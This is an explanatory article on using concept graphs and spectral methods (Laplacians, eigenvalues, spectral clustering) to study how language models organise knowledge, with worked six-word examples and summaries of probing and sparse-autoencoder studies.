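# Graph and spectral analysis of how language models organise concepts

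## What does it mean to treat a model's knowledge as a network of concepts?

Graph analysis studies how a language model organises what it knows. Researchers choose a set of concepts, measure how strongly one model relates them to each other, and record the result as a network called a concept graph. Each concept is a point, and each measured relation is a line between two points. Spectral analysis computes the graph's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that summarise its overall shape, such as whether it forms one tightly connected group or several loosely connected ones. Both techniques are older than today's language models. Psychologists have drawn networks of human word knowledge since the 1960s, and by 2009 computational linguists were computing the eigenvalues of word networks.

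This approach is appealing because ordinary tests miss this kind of organisation. A benchmark score is the share of thousands of separate questions that a model answers correctly. Two models can get the same score even if one knows some subjects well and others hardly at all, while the other has gaps scattered across every subject.

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. During training, it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions to make later ones more accurate. Given a prompt, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an answer is produced by picking tokens one after another. The model computes these probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of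 numbers, often thousands long. These lists are called hidden activations because they sit between the input and the output, where users don't see them. A word's activations depend on the words around it, so "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

You can think of such a list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the arrows point almost the same way. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it gives 0, because the arrows are at right angles. Opposite arrows score −1.

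### A graph of six words

Take three tools and three foods. Suppose that some test of a model links every pair of tools, every pair of foods, and also knife with bread. The six concepts are the graph's nodes and the seven links are its edges. The adjacency matrix records them in a table, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge:

| | saw | axe | knife | bread | cheese | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
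| **saw** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **axe** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **knife** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **bread** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **cheese** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **apple** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most concept graphs also have weights, so a cell holds a measured strength, say 0.7, instead of a 1. Some graphs are directed, meaning an edge can run from knife to bread without one running back.

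A node's degree is its number of edges, so knife has degree 3 and saw has degree 2. A path is a chain of edges between two nodes. The shortest path from saw to cheese goes through knife and bread and has three edges. The average path length is the mean length of the shortest paths between all 15 pairs of nodes, which is 1.8 here.

The clustering coefficient of a node is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. Saw has two neighbours, axe and knife, which are linked, so its coefficient is 1. Knife has three neighbours, and only one of the three possible pairs, saw and axe, is linked, so its coefficient is 1/3. The average over the whole graph is 0.78.

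Modularity is calculated for a particular division of the graph into groups. With tools in one group and foods in the other, six of the seven edges (86%) fall within a group. If you rewired the graph at random but kept each node's degree the same, you would expect about half the edges to fall within a group. The difference, 0.36, is the modularity. In real studies, researchers don't know the right groups in advance, so they use an algorithm to search for a division with high modularity.

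### Networks of human words, and of word statistics

The idea that knowledge is a network of concepts comes from psychology. *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks* (Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2005) describes Collins and Quillian's 1969 proposal that people store concepts in a tree, with robin under bird and bird under animal, and facts like "has wings" attached at the highest level where they hold. A tree suits few domains other than animals. Later models instead allowed links between any two associated concepts, but the resulting networks had no large-scale structure.

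Steyvers and Tenenbaum built a graph of words from an existing experiment in which more than 6,000 people had seen cue words and written down the first word that came to mind. They joined two words whenever at least two people had given one in response to the other. The graph had 5,018 words, each with 22 neighbours on average, or 0.44% of the vocabulary. Even so, the shortest path between two words averaged only about 3 steps and was never longer than 5.

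A random graph of the same size and density also has short paths, but it has much less clustering. The clustering coefficient was 0.186 in the word graph and about 0.004 in the random one. Networks that combine short paths with high clustering have a "small-world" structure, and Steyvers and Tenenbaum found the same structure in Roget's thesaurus and in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings. They also found hubs, which are the few words, such as "food" and "money", that have very many links.

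Those graphs came from people, but Biemann, Choudhury and Mukherjee (2009), in *Syntax is from Mars while Semantics from Venus!*, built two from the text of English Wikipedia. For the syntactic graph, they counted how often each of the 200 most frequent words appeared in each of the four positions nearest a given word, which produced a list of 800 counts per word. They drew an edge between two words if the cosine similarity of their lists exceeded 0.66. The semantic graph covered only nouns, which they compared by grammatical partners, such as the verbs that take them as objects and the adjectives that modify them.

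The eigenvalues of the two graphs differed sharply. Large eigenvalues mark patterns that many rows of the adjacency matrix share. In the syntactic graph of 1,000 words, the ten largest accounted for 75% of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the semantic graph, the ten largest accounted for 40%, and it took 500 to reach 75%. So a few principles organise the syntactic graph, and they match familiar classes like nouns, adjectives and prepositions. The semantic graph has small, tight groups around a big core of ambiguous words that no eigenvector divides neatly. Biemann and colleagues compared the syntactic graph to a crystalline solid and the semantic one to an amorphous solid.

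Some of this contrast may come from how Biemann and colleagues built the graphs. One keeps every edge above a fixed similarity, while the other keeps the 200 strongest edges for each noun. They cite earlier work in which small changes to the threshold made little difference, but they did not use the same method for both kinds of similarity. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a language model's concepts separate into distinct groups, since the statistics of word meaning may not.

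### Five ways to get a graph from a language model

The edges of a concept graph are harder to choose than the nodes, and researchers have found five main sources for the edges.

One way to link concepts in a network is to compare the probabilities a model gives to different answers. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this method for 170 countries in nine domains, including food, religion and currency. The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each answer on an exhaustive list, according to *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI. Two countries get a strong link, or edge, if their probabilities are similar.

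A second approach takes all its edges from an existing knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "A is the son of B". In *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) turn each fact into a sentence and ask the model whether it is true or false. They use the answers only to give each node a score, called its knowledgeability, which is the share of that entity's facts that the model accepts.

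Researchers can also run psychologists' experiments on models, collecting free associations or similarity judgements. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave three models about 12,000 cue words, 100 times each, and asked for three associations every time. If "cat" comes up 20 times in response to "dog", the edge from dog to cat has weight 20. To collect similarity judgements, researchers may ask a model to rate how alike two things are, or to choose which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 of these three-word judgements from each of 77 models.

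Distances between hidden activations are another source. *The Culture Within* (2026) averages a model's activations over many records about each of 75 countries, then subtracts the average of all the countries, leaving only how each country differs from the rest. The distances between the results give a value for each of the 2,775 pairs of countries. *From Stories to Features* (2026) similarly uses cosine similarities between 1,036 concept vectors. Both papers compare models using these tables of distances or similarities, because activations from different models are lists of numbers that differ in length and whose entries have no common meaning, so they cannot be compared directly.

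The last source is the co-activation of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts, called features, which people can often name. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran 50,000 documents through the small open model Gemma-2-2b and counted how often each pair of features was active within the same block of 256 tokens. Pairs that are often active together get strong edges.

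Only the last two of these methods, activation distances and SAE features, use the model's internal activity. The others use its output, which includes the probabilities in answer distributions even though a chat window does not normally display them.

Hidden activations are available only to people who have the model itself, which rules out most outside work on closed commercial systems. Abramski and colleagues add that activations depend on context, so a researcher who wants one vector per word has to combine many, and this can distort the similarities. Prompting avoids the problem and lets researchers give models and humans the same test, but it shows only what the model does when asked in a certain way.

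The choice of test also affects the results. In *Measuring individual semantic networks*, Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2024) simulated people with known networks, generated free associations and relatedness ratings from those networks, and tried to recover the networks from the responses. The recovered clustering, path lengths and other measures were often far from the true values, and the error depended on the method. A clustering coefficient from free associations therefore cannot be compared directly with one from ratings. Comparisons within one method and design were much more reliable.

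### Attention graphs are a different thing

A search for "spectral analysis" and "language models" mostly returns work on graphs other than concept networks. According to *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026), recent research in this area has focused on detecting hallucinations and verifying reasoning. Much of it uses attention graphs, whose nodes are the tokens of a single prompt. For each token, the model's attention mechanism determines how much to draw on each of the others, and these amounts define the connections between the nodes.

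*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) uses attention graphs to judge whether mathematical proofs are valid. The method feeds a proof to a model, averages the attention weights in both directions between each pair of tokens, and computes the graph Laplacian, a matrix that combines the edges with the node degrees. It then measures, among other things, how smoothly the hidden activations vary between strongly linked tokens. The activations varied more smoothly for valid proofs. Across seven models, one cut-off on one measure sorted valid from invalid proofs with 86–96% accuracy when Noël tuned the cut-off on the same data, and 83–86% under stricter cross-validation.

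These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. In the original data, people had written the valid proofs and models had written the invalid ones, so the method could be partly detecting authorship. When Noël damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or swapping in wrong lemmas, the measure still separated them from the originals, but by a much smaller margin than in the main comparison. Noël also relabelled 33 to 51 proofs per model as valid after the proof-checking software had rejected them. The candidates for relabelling came from cases where the spectral method disagreed with the checker, which biases the labels in the method's favour.

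Attention graphs and concept graphs are easy to confuse because they share much of their mathematics, but they describe different things. An attention graph belongs to one piece of text, and a new prompt produces a new graph. It may help to show whether a proof in that text is valid, but it contains no information about whether the model places knives closer to saws than to cheese, which is the kind of relationship a concept graph describes.

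### What "coherent" can mean

Researchers use the word "coherent" for at least four different properties of a model's knowledge, and a model can have some of them without the others.

The simplest property is clustering, which means that related items sit together, as the tools and foods do in the six-word graph. Another is consistency, which means that the same structure appears when the test changes. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, show that a model can have the first without the second. They gave people and OpenAI's GPT-3 the same three tasks, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians: listing features, choosing the closer of two words, and rating pairs. Most of the structures they got from GPT-3 separated the tools from the animals, so it did well on clustering.

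But the distances from GPT-3's pair ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the distances from either of its other two tasks. For people, the figure was at least 72% for every pair of tasks, even though the feature lists came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other data came from Americans. GPT-3 is a very old model, and its score is weak evidence about current ones. Researchers are still working on the property. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) defines it as how often a model's use of a concept when writing an answer matches its use when evaluating one.

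Coherence can also mean that a model that knows something also knows its prerequisites. An undirected edge cannot express this, because it doesn't show which concept depends on the other. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3. Such a model might place addition right next to multiplication and pass any test of clustering, despite lacking a prerequisite for multiplication. Cui and colleagues suspect that its correct product comes from memorisation or surface patterns. They tested eight models on school mathematics and found that the models frequently got a question right while failing its prerequisites, a problem that accuracy scores mostly hid. Human students also slip on easy questions and guess hard ones, so it makes more sense to compare models with real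 students than with a perfect score.

Finally, we can check whether a graph agrees with people or the world, since a tidy, stable graph can still be wrong. MBZUAI reports that in the study of 170 countries, all eight models put food in the same category as currency, with high variation and no shared structure. But real cuisines share ingredients and ways of cooking with their neighbours.

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong about the world. The eight models were unanimous about food. In *The Culture Within*, three models from different developers also arranged countries in much the same way, and the paper's preferred explanation is that all three learned from similar text. Models that learn from similar text are likely to share its errors too.

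## What do the eigenvalues of a concept graph reveal?

You can find the groups in a six-word graph by drawing it, but a drawing of a thousand concepts with a weight on every link is too tangled to read, so researchers compute the graph's eigenvalues instead. The eigenvalues show how many separate pieces the graph has and how easily it could be split. To find which concepts are in each piece, researchers need the corresponding eigenvectors.

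We can assign a number to each concept. A matrix with one row per concept turns this list of numbers into a new list. Each new entry is a weighted sum of the old entries, with the weights taken from one row of the matrix. The new list usually has a different pattern from the old one, but for a few lists, called eigenvectors, the matrix just multiplies every entry by the same factor. That factor is the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix for six concepts has six eigenvalues, counting repeats, and together they make up its spectrum.

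For example, a graph might contain three animals (dog, cat, horse) and three tools (hammer, saw, axe). Each group forms a triangle and a bridge links horse with hammer, so the graph has the same shape as the earlier one of tools and foods. Every edge has a weight of 1.

### The Laplacian

Most spectral analysis of graphs starts from the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. Here W is the adjacency matrix, and D is a matrix with each concept's degree on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a weighted graph, a concept's degree is the sum of the weights on its edges. For the two triangles, the Laplacian is:

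| | dog | cat | horse | hammer | saw | axe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **horse** | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **hammer** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **saw** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **axe** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

If x is a list with one number per concept, multiplying the dog row by x gives 2 × dog − cat − horse. This equals (dog − cat) + (dog − horse), the sum of the differences between dog's number and each neighbour's number.

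To get a single figure for the whole graph, multiply each entry of Lx by the matching entry of x and add up the results. Mathematicians write this as x′Lx. The D part contributes each concept's degree times its squared number. A degree is a sum of edge weights, so an edge of weight w between concepts i and j adds wxᵢ² through one end and wxⱼ² through the other. The W part contains the same edge twice, once from each end, and subtracts 2wxᵢxⱼ. Altogether the edge contributes w(xᵢ² + xⱼ² − 2xᵢxⱼ), which is w(xᵢ − xⱼ)². Adding up all the edges gives the identity behind everything else here:

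x′Lx = the sum, over all edges, of w(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

This sum is the Dirichlet energy of x, and it is low when strongly linked concepts have similar numbers. If every animal gets 1 and every tool gets −1, only the bridge contributes, and the energy is (1 − (−1))² = 4. If the signs alternate down the list (dog 1, cat −1, horse 1, and so on), five of the seven edges join opposite numbers and the energy is 20.

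If x is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then Lx = λx, so λ is the eigenvector's energy, x′Lx, divided by the sum of its squared entries. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly over the graph, changing little across strong links, while those with large eigenvalues change sharply between neighbours. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because a list that gives every concept the same number has no differences between concepts and therefore zero energy.

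The same energy can be defined when each concept has an activation vector instead of one number, by replacing squared differences with squared distances. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) uses this energy to explain why a model's activations become smoother over a graph of words as the model processes a long random walk on that graph.

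The identity requires a symmetric matrix, and the energies are guaranteed to be non-negative only if the weights are. Concept graphs often violate both conditions, since cosine similarities can be negative and free associations have a direction. Researchers then have to clip or rescale the weights and merge the two directions, which can change the spectrum.

### Reading the spectrum of two triangles

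The eigenvalues of the two-triangle graph are 0, 0.438, 3, 3, 3 and 4.562. The eigenvector for 0.438 is proportional to (1, 1, 0.562, −0.562, −1, −1), in the order dog, cat, horse, hammer, saw, axe. You can check dog's entry by adding its differences from the entries for cat and horse. The sum is (1 − 1) + (1 − 0.562) = 0.438, which equals the eigenvalue times dog's entry of 1.

This is the Fiedler vector, named after Miroslav Fiedler, who proposed in 1973 to use it for dividing graphs. Its entries are positive for the animals and negative for the tools. The entries for horse and hammer are closest to zero because the bridge connects them. The eigenvectors for eigenvalue 3 contain finer contrasts, such as dog against cat, and the one for 4.562 has its largest difference between horse and hammer.

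Changing the bridge changes the second eigenvalue, often called the Fiedler value:

| Graph | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Two triangles, no bridge | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Bridge of weight 0.1 | 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3, 3.136 |
| Bridge of weight 1 | 0, 0.438, 3, 3, 3, 4.562 |
| All 15 pairs linked | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |

Without the bridge, two eigenvalues are zero. In general, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. Von Luxburg (2007) proves this from the energy identity in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. The energy is zero only when the numbers at both ends of every edge are equal, so the numbers must be constant within each piece, but each piece can have its own constant.

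A small Fiedler value means that the graph is weakly connected across some division, but the graph may not have two natural groups. Suppose 20 words form a chain, each linked only to the next, like words for temperatures from freezing to boiling. The Fiedler value is 0.025, far below that of the two triangles, although no point on the chain is an obvious place to divide it.

Fiedler values also depend on the size of the graph and the scale of its weights. A fully linked graph of 100 concepts has a Fiedler value of 100, compared with 6 for six concepts, and doubling every weight doubles every eigenvalue. This makes it hard to compare domains of different sizes, or models when one gives systematically higher similarities. The normalised Laplacian reduces the problem by taking degrees into account. One version, D⁻¹L, divides each row of L by that concept's degree. Another, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2),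 has the same eigenvalues but stays symmetric. These eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, and doubling every weight leaves them unchanged. For the two triangles they are 0, 0.205, 1.167, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.629.

### From eigenvectors to groups

Spectral clustering turns the eigenvectors into groups:

1. Choose the number of groups, k, and compute a Laplacian.
2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Each concept's row now contains k coordinates.
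3. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the rows, usually k-means. It places k centres, assigns each concept to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its concepts, and repeats until nothing changes.

For the two triangles with k = 2, the first column is the same for every word and the second is the Fiedler vector. The animals have coordinates between 0.562 and 1 and the tools between −1 and −0.562, so k-means separates the two groups easily.

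The method works because it approximately minimises a quantity called RatioCut. A good division should cut little edge weight, but minimising that weight alone often separates a single stray concept from the rest. As one remedy, RatioCut divides the weight of the cut by the size of each group and adds the two results. Cutting the bridge gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67, while separating dog from everything else gives 2/1 + 2/5 = 2.4. Minimising RatioCut exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for all large graphs.

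RatioCut can also be written as an energy. If the concepts in one of two equal groups are given the value 1 and those in the other −1, the energy is RatioCut times the number of concepts. The two triangles have an energy of 4 because they contain 6 concepts and their RatioCut is about 0.67. Unequal groups need values other than 1 and −1, but the same idea applies. Minimising the energy becomes easy if each concept can take any value, as long as the values average zero and the vector they form has a fixed length. The solution is the Fiedler vector.

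The easy problem can have a very different answer from the hard one. Von Luxburg describes a family of graphs, found by Guattery and Miller, that look like ladders with some rungs missing. In the 40-node version, the best balanced division cuts 2 edges, but spectral clustering splits the ladder lengthwise and cuts 10.

Von Luxburg recommends D⁻¹L. The plain Laplacian can produce useless single-point groups even as the data grows, whereas the normalised versions converge to a stable division under mild conditions. D⁻¹L can also be interpreted as describing a walker who moves from concept to concept, choosing each edge with a probability proportional to its weight. Normalised clustering looks for groups that the walker rarely leaves. In the two triangles, over a long walk, one in seven steps from an animal leads to a tool.

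She also advises against clustering with the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix itself. That method uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and one big group can supply several of them. Suppose 20 animals form two tight sets of ten with one link between them, and three tools form a separate triangle. The two largest eigenvalues are both about 9, and both come from the animals. The tools' largest eigenvalue is only 2, so an analysis of the top two eigenvectors would miss the tools completely.

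### How many groups are there?

Spectral clustering needs the number of groups, k, in advance. The eigengap rule sets k to the number of small eigenvalues before the largest jump. For the two triangles, the largest jump is from 0.438 to 3, after the second eigenvalue, so the rule gives two groups. For the fully linked graph, the largest jump is from 0 to 6, after the first eigenvalue, so it gives one group.

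The usual justification starts from a graph in k separate pieces, which has exactly k zero eigenvalues. Adding weak links between the pieces changes the matrix a little. Davis and Kahan proved that the eigenvectors then move by at most the size of the change divided by the gap. With a bridge of weight 0.1, for example, the Fiedler vector is (1, 1, 0.936, −0.936, −1, −1), which is nearly constant within each group. *Spectral Concentration and Greedy k-Clustering* (Dey, Peng and colleagues, 2014) builds on a result in the other direction, that a large enough gap after the k-th eigenvalue guarantees a division into k groups that are well connected inside and weakly connected to each other.

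We can learn little from these results about graphs without a large gap, and concept graphs may often lack one. Von Luxburg drew 200 points from four overlapping bell curves and gradually widened the curves. The jump after the fourth eigenvalue was clear at first, then became harder to see and eventually disappeared. By then even a person looking at the data couldn't easily tell that there were four groups, so it is hard to count this as a flaw in the rule.

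Nested groups cause a different problem, because more than one number of groups is correct. For example, a graph might contain three pets, three farm animals, three workshop tools and three kitchen tools. Each pair has a weight of 1 within a set, 0.2 between the two sets of animals or the two sets of tools, and 0.02 between any animal and any tool. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.24, 1.32, 1.32 and then eight of 3.72, so the largest jump gives four groups. If the 0.2 weights rise to 0.4, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.24, 2.52, 2.52 and eight of 4.32, and the largest jump gives two groups. Both graphs contain both levels of grouping, so a study that reports only the number of groups could mistake this change for a major reorganisation.

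Unequal groups are even harder to separate. In *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering*, Nadler and Galun generated 1,000 points in one wide cloud and two small, tight ones. The second eigenvector separated the wide cloud from the small pair, but the third and fourth only described positions inside the wide cloud, and only the fifth separated the two small ones. The first three eigenvectors were therefore not enough to find three obvious groups. This happened because small eigenvalues correspond to slow movements of the random walker, which took longer to cross the wide cloud than to move between the small ones. A concept graph with one broad, loose domain and two compact ones could easily have the same problem.

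Using five eigenvectors didn't fix it. Adjusting the similarity measure to the local density of points helped when the wide cloud was sparse, but failed when the cloud contained 80% of the points. Nadler and Galun also constructed an example with a ball of points beside a long thin strip. Splitting the strip in half scores best on the normalised cut measure in this example, so even an exact solution would give the wrong groups.

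Later work has tried to fix the rule. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) searches for a gap repeatedly instead of relying on a single search, and *Path-Based Spectral Clustering* (2017) gives conditions under which the gap indicates the correct number of clusters if distances depend on paths through the data. For a concept graph, a clear gap is decent evidence of groups, but the lack of one is weak evidence against them.

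### Two things called "spectral analysis"

Many papers on the "spectrum" of a language model's activations compute it from a covariance matrix rather than a graph. This matrix records how the entries of the activation vectors rise and fall together across many inputs. If each vector has 4,096 entries, the matrix has 4,096 rows, however many concepts the researchers test. Its eigenvectors are directions in the activation space, and its eigenvalues measure how much the activations vary along them. The large eigenvalues are the important ones here. When researchers report that a model's eigenvalues fall off as a power law, they usually mean the eigenvalues of this covariance matrix.

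The two kinds of spectrum can respond differently to the same change in the data. Suppose that each word's activation is a single number: 9, 10 and 11 for the animals, and −9, −10 and −11 for the tools. The variance, which is the only covariance eigenvalue, is about 101. If the groups move apart, to 99, 100 and 101 and their negatives, the variance rises to about 10,001. A graph that links each word to its two nearest neighbours consists of the same two separate triangles in both cases, with eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Its eigenvalues stay the same because it records only which words are neighbours, not how far apart the groups are.

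A dominant covariance eigenvalue also does not indicate that words form groups. Twenty words evenly spaced along a line have all their variance in one direction, but the eigenvalues of their chain graph are 0, 0.025, 0.098, 0.218, 0.382 and so on, with no clear jump near the start to suggest groups.

Some studies analyse both the graph and the activations. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* uses the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian to measure how well connected a model's attention graph is. To colour its pictures of the graph, it decomposes the hidden activations directly, a method closely related to covariance analysis. For inputs of 500 tokens, three components captured an average of 75% of the activations' total squared size. That percentage and the Laplacian eigenvalue come from different matrices, so one can't be substituted for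 the other.

Concept-graph studies also compute eigenvalues of the adjacency or similarity matrix, where large values again indicate widely shared patterns. Two measures summarise how these eigenvalues are spread. Effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns the matrix contains, and the spectral gap ratio compares its largest eigenvalue with the next largest. This ratio differs from the eigengap used to choose the number of groups, which is a gap between the Laplacian's smallest eigenvalues.

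### Different graphs with the same eigenvalues

Reducing a graph to its eigenvalues loses information. Yoon (2025), in *Graph Laplacians with Higher Accuracy*, gives two graphs of six nodes and seven edges with the same Laplacian spectrum. The first is a triangle and a square that share a node. In the second, two hubs link to the same three nodes, and the sixth node links only to one of those three. Both graphs have the eigenvalues 0, 0.764, 2, 3, 3 and 5.236, but the average clustering coefficient is 0.36 in the first and 0 in the second, which has no triangles.

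Such coincidences aren't especially rare among small unweighted graphs. According to figures collected by Yoon, 4 of the 156 graphs with six nodes share their Laplacian spectrum with another graph, as do 42,595 of the 274,668 graphs with nine nodes (15.5%). Van Dam and Haemers wrote in *Which graphs are determined by their spectrum?* (2002) that the answer was still unknown for almost all graphs. Koval and Kwan, in *Exponentially Many Graphs Are Determined by Their Spectrum* (2024), credit them with the conjecture that almost every graph has a unique adjacency spectrum.

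*On Spectral Graph Determination* (Sason, Krupnik and colleagues, 2024) explains that what the eigenvalues determine about a graph depends on the matrix used. For an unweighted graph, the Laplacian spectrum determines the number of edges and connected pieces, but not the number of triangles. The adjacency spectrum determines the number of edges and triangles, but not the number of pieces. The normalised Laplacian spectrum doesn't even determine the number of edges. For example, a square has four edges and a hub with three spokes has three, but both have eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2. Boulet (2009) shows that a graph can also have the same Laplacian spectrum as a set of separate, fully linked groups without being made up of such groups.

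Measured weights make exact matches between different graphs less likely, but a more basic problem is that a spectrum doesn't record which concept is at which node. Sason and colleagues list two triangles joined by a bridge as one of the shapes with a unique Laplacian spectrum, so among unweighted graphs the eigenvalues 0, 0.438, 3, 3, 3 and 4.562 identify the shape completely. But if a model grouped dog with saw and axe, and cat with horse and hammer, the eigenvalues would be the same. They are also the same for the earlier graph of tools and foods. Only the eigenvectors, or the edges themselves, show which concepts are grouped together.

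Graphs built from two models can have similar eigenvalues even when their same-numbered eigenvectors correspond only weakly. Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, built one graph from an image model's activations for 1,000 photos and another from a text model's activations for their captions. After rescaling, the first 50 non-trivial eigenvalues of the two graphs differed by only 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Sarkar fitted a map between the two sets of eigenvectors, same-numbered eigenvectors accounted for less than 5% of the match on average, compared with about 2% for random matching.

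Both figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Rescaling makes both lists of eigenvalues end at 1, so they would look somewhat alike in any case. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix or swap places after a tiny change in the graph, so matching them by their order can miss real agreement.

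## Do related concepts cluster inside the model?

Related concepts tend to cluster inside the models researchers have examined, but many of the clusters differ from the groups a person would make. Some are based on spelling or grammar, and the largest are based on the type of document the concepts appear in, such as computer code or everyday conversation.

### Early studies of words

Before looking for groups, researchers checked whether models contain information about how concepts are related. In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) tested nine models, including BERT and GPT-2, against WordNet, which records facts like "a poodle is a kind of dog". They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations for two concepts whether one is a kind of the other. None of the test concepts appeared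 in the probe's training data.

The probe's F1 scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links that the probe finds. When Aspillaga and colleagues replaced the activations with random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, so the probe was getting its information from the models.

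They then used the probe's predictions to rebuild a tree of 46 WordNet concepts. BERT did best, with trees that were on average 49 edits from the correct one, and Word2Vec did worst, with an average of 59. Deleting all 46 concepts and reinserting them correctly would take 92 edits, so even BERT's trees were rough copies. The main categories were recognisable, but many of the finer relations were wrong.

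A successful probe doesn't show that related concepts are close together. In this study, only a nonlinear probe could recover the WordNet tree, after simple linear probes failed. A map of distances between activations might therefore not have shown the tree at all.

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) used a method called ConceptX to look for groups directly in model activations. They collected activations for about 25,000 words, each in up to ten contexts, from seven models. For each layer, they treated every activation as its own cluster, then repeatedly merged similar clusters until 1,000 remained. They compared these with human-defined categories, such as suffixes, parts of speech and WordNet groups, and counted a match when the agreement was at least 90%.

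About half of the clusters matched a human category, from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R. But a match didn't always mean that the words were related in meaning. XLM-R, which was trained on many languages and splits words into small pieces, had many clusters of words that simply shared a string of letters. WordNet groups, such as words for parts of the face, accounted for only 11–21% of clusters, depending on the model. Clusters based on spelling were mostly in the lower layers and those based on grammar mostly in the higher ones, so whether related concepts cluster depends partly on the layer.

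### What a sparse autoencoder does

Both of these studies started from words, but a word's activation mixes many things, including its meaning, its grammatical role and the subject of the passage. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction for each coefficient and uses them to rebuild the activation:

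rebuilt activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Here f₁ is the first coefficient, d₁ is its direction, and b is a constant. For the word "dogs", the sum might be 5 times a direction for dogs plus 2 times a direction for plurals. Training minimises the squared difference between the rebuilt activation and the original, plus a penalty for using many coefficients. Each coefficient and its direction make up a feature, which "fires" when the coefficient is above zero or a small cut-off.

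The training data contains no labels for the features, so researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it activates most strongly, or by asking another language model to read them.

A concept graph can connect features that fire in the same passages, which are functionally related, or features whose directions have a high cosine similarity, which are geometrically related. Neither relation implies the other. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that a high cosine similarity shows that two features push the activation in similar directions, but not whether they fire on the same tokens or whether one affects the other.

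### Which features fire together?

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of relation in Gemma-2-2b. In the version of their study published in *Entropy* in 2025, they used an SAE for layer 12 with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active on each token. They counted how often two features fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They used documents from The Pile, a large collection that includes web pages, scientific papers and code, and took up to four blocks from each.

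Two common features will often fire together by chance, so a raw count isn't a good edge weight. Li and colleagues tried five measures that adjust the count. Suppose that in 1,000 blocks, feature A fires in 100, feature B fires in 50, and both fire in 40. Then A fires alone in 60 blocks, B fires alone in 10, and neither fires in 890. If A and B were independent, we would expect both to fire in only 5 blocks (a tenth of B's 50), and neither to fire in 855.

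| Measure | Calculation | A and B | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (both + neither) / all blocks | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Jaccard | both / blocks where at least one fires | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Dice | 2 × both / (A's total + B's total) | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Overlap | both / the smaller total | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Phi | the correlation between A firing and B firing | 0.54 | 0 |

Phi is (both × neither − A alone × B alone) / √(A fires × A silent × B fires × B silent), where each term is a count. Here that is (40 × 890 − 60 × 10) / √(100 × 900 × 50 × 950) ≈ 0.54.

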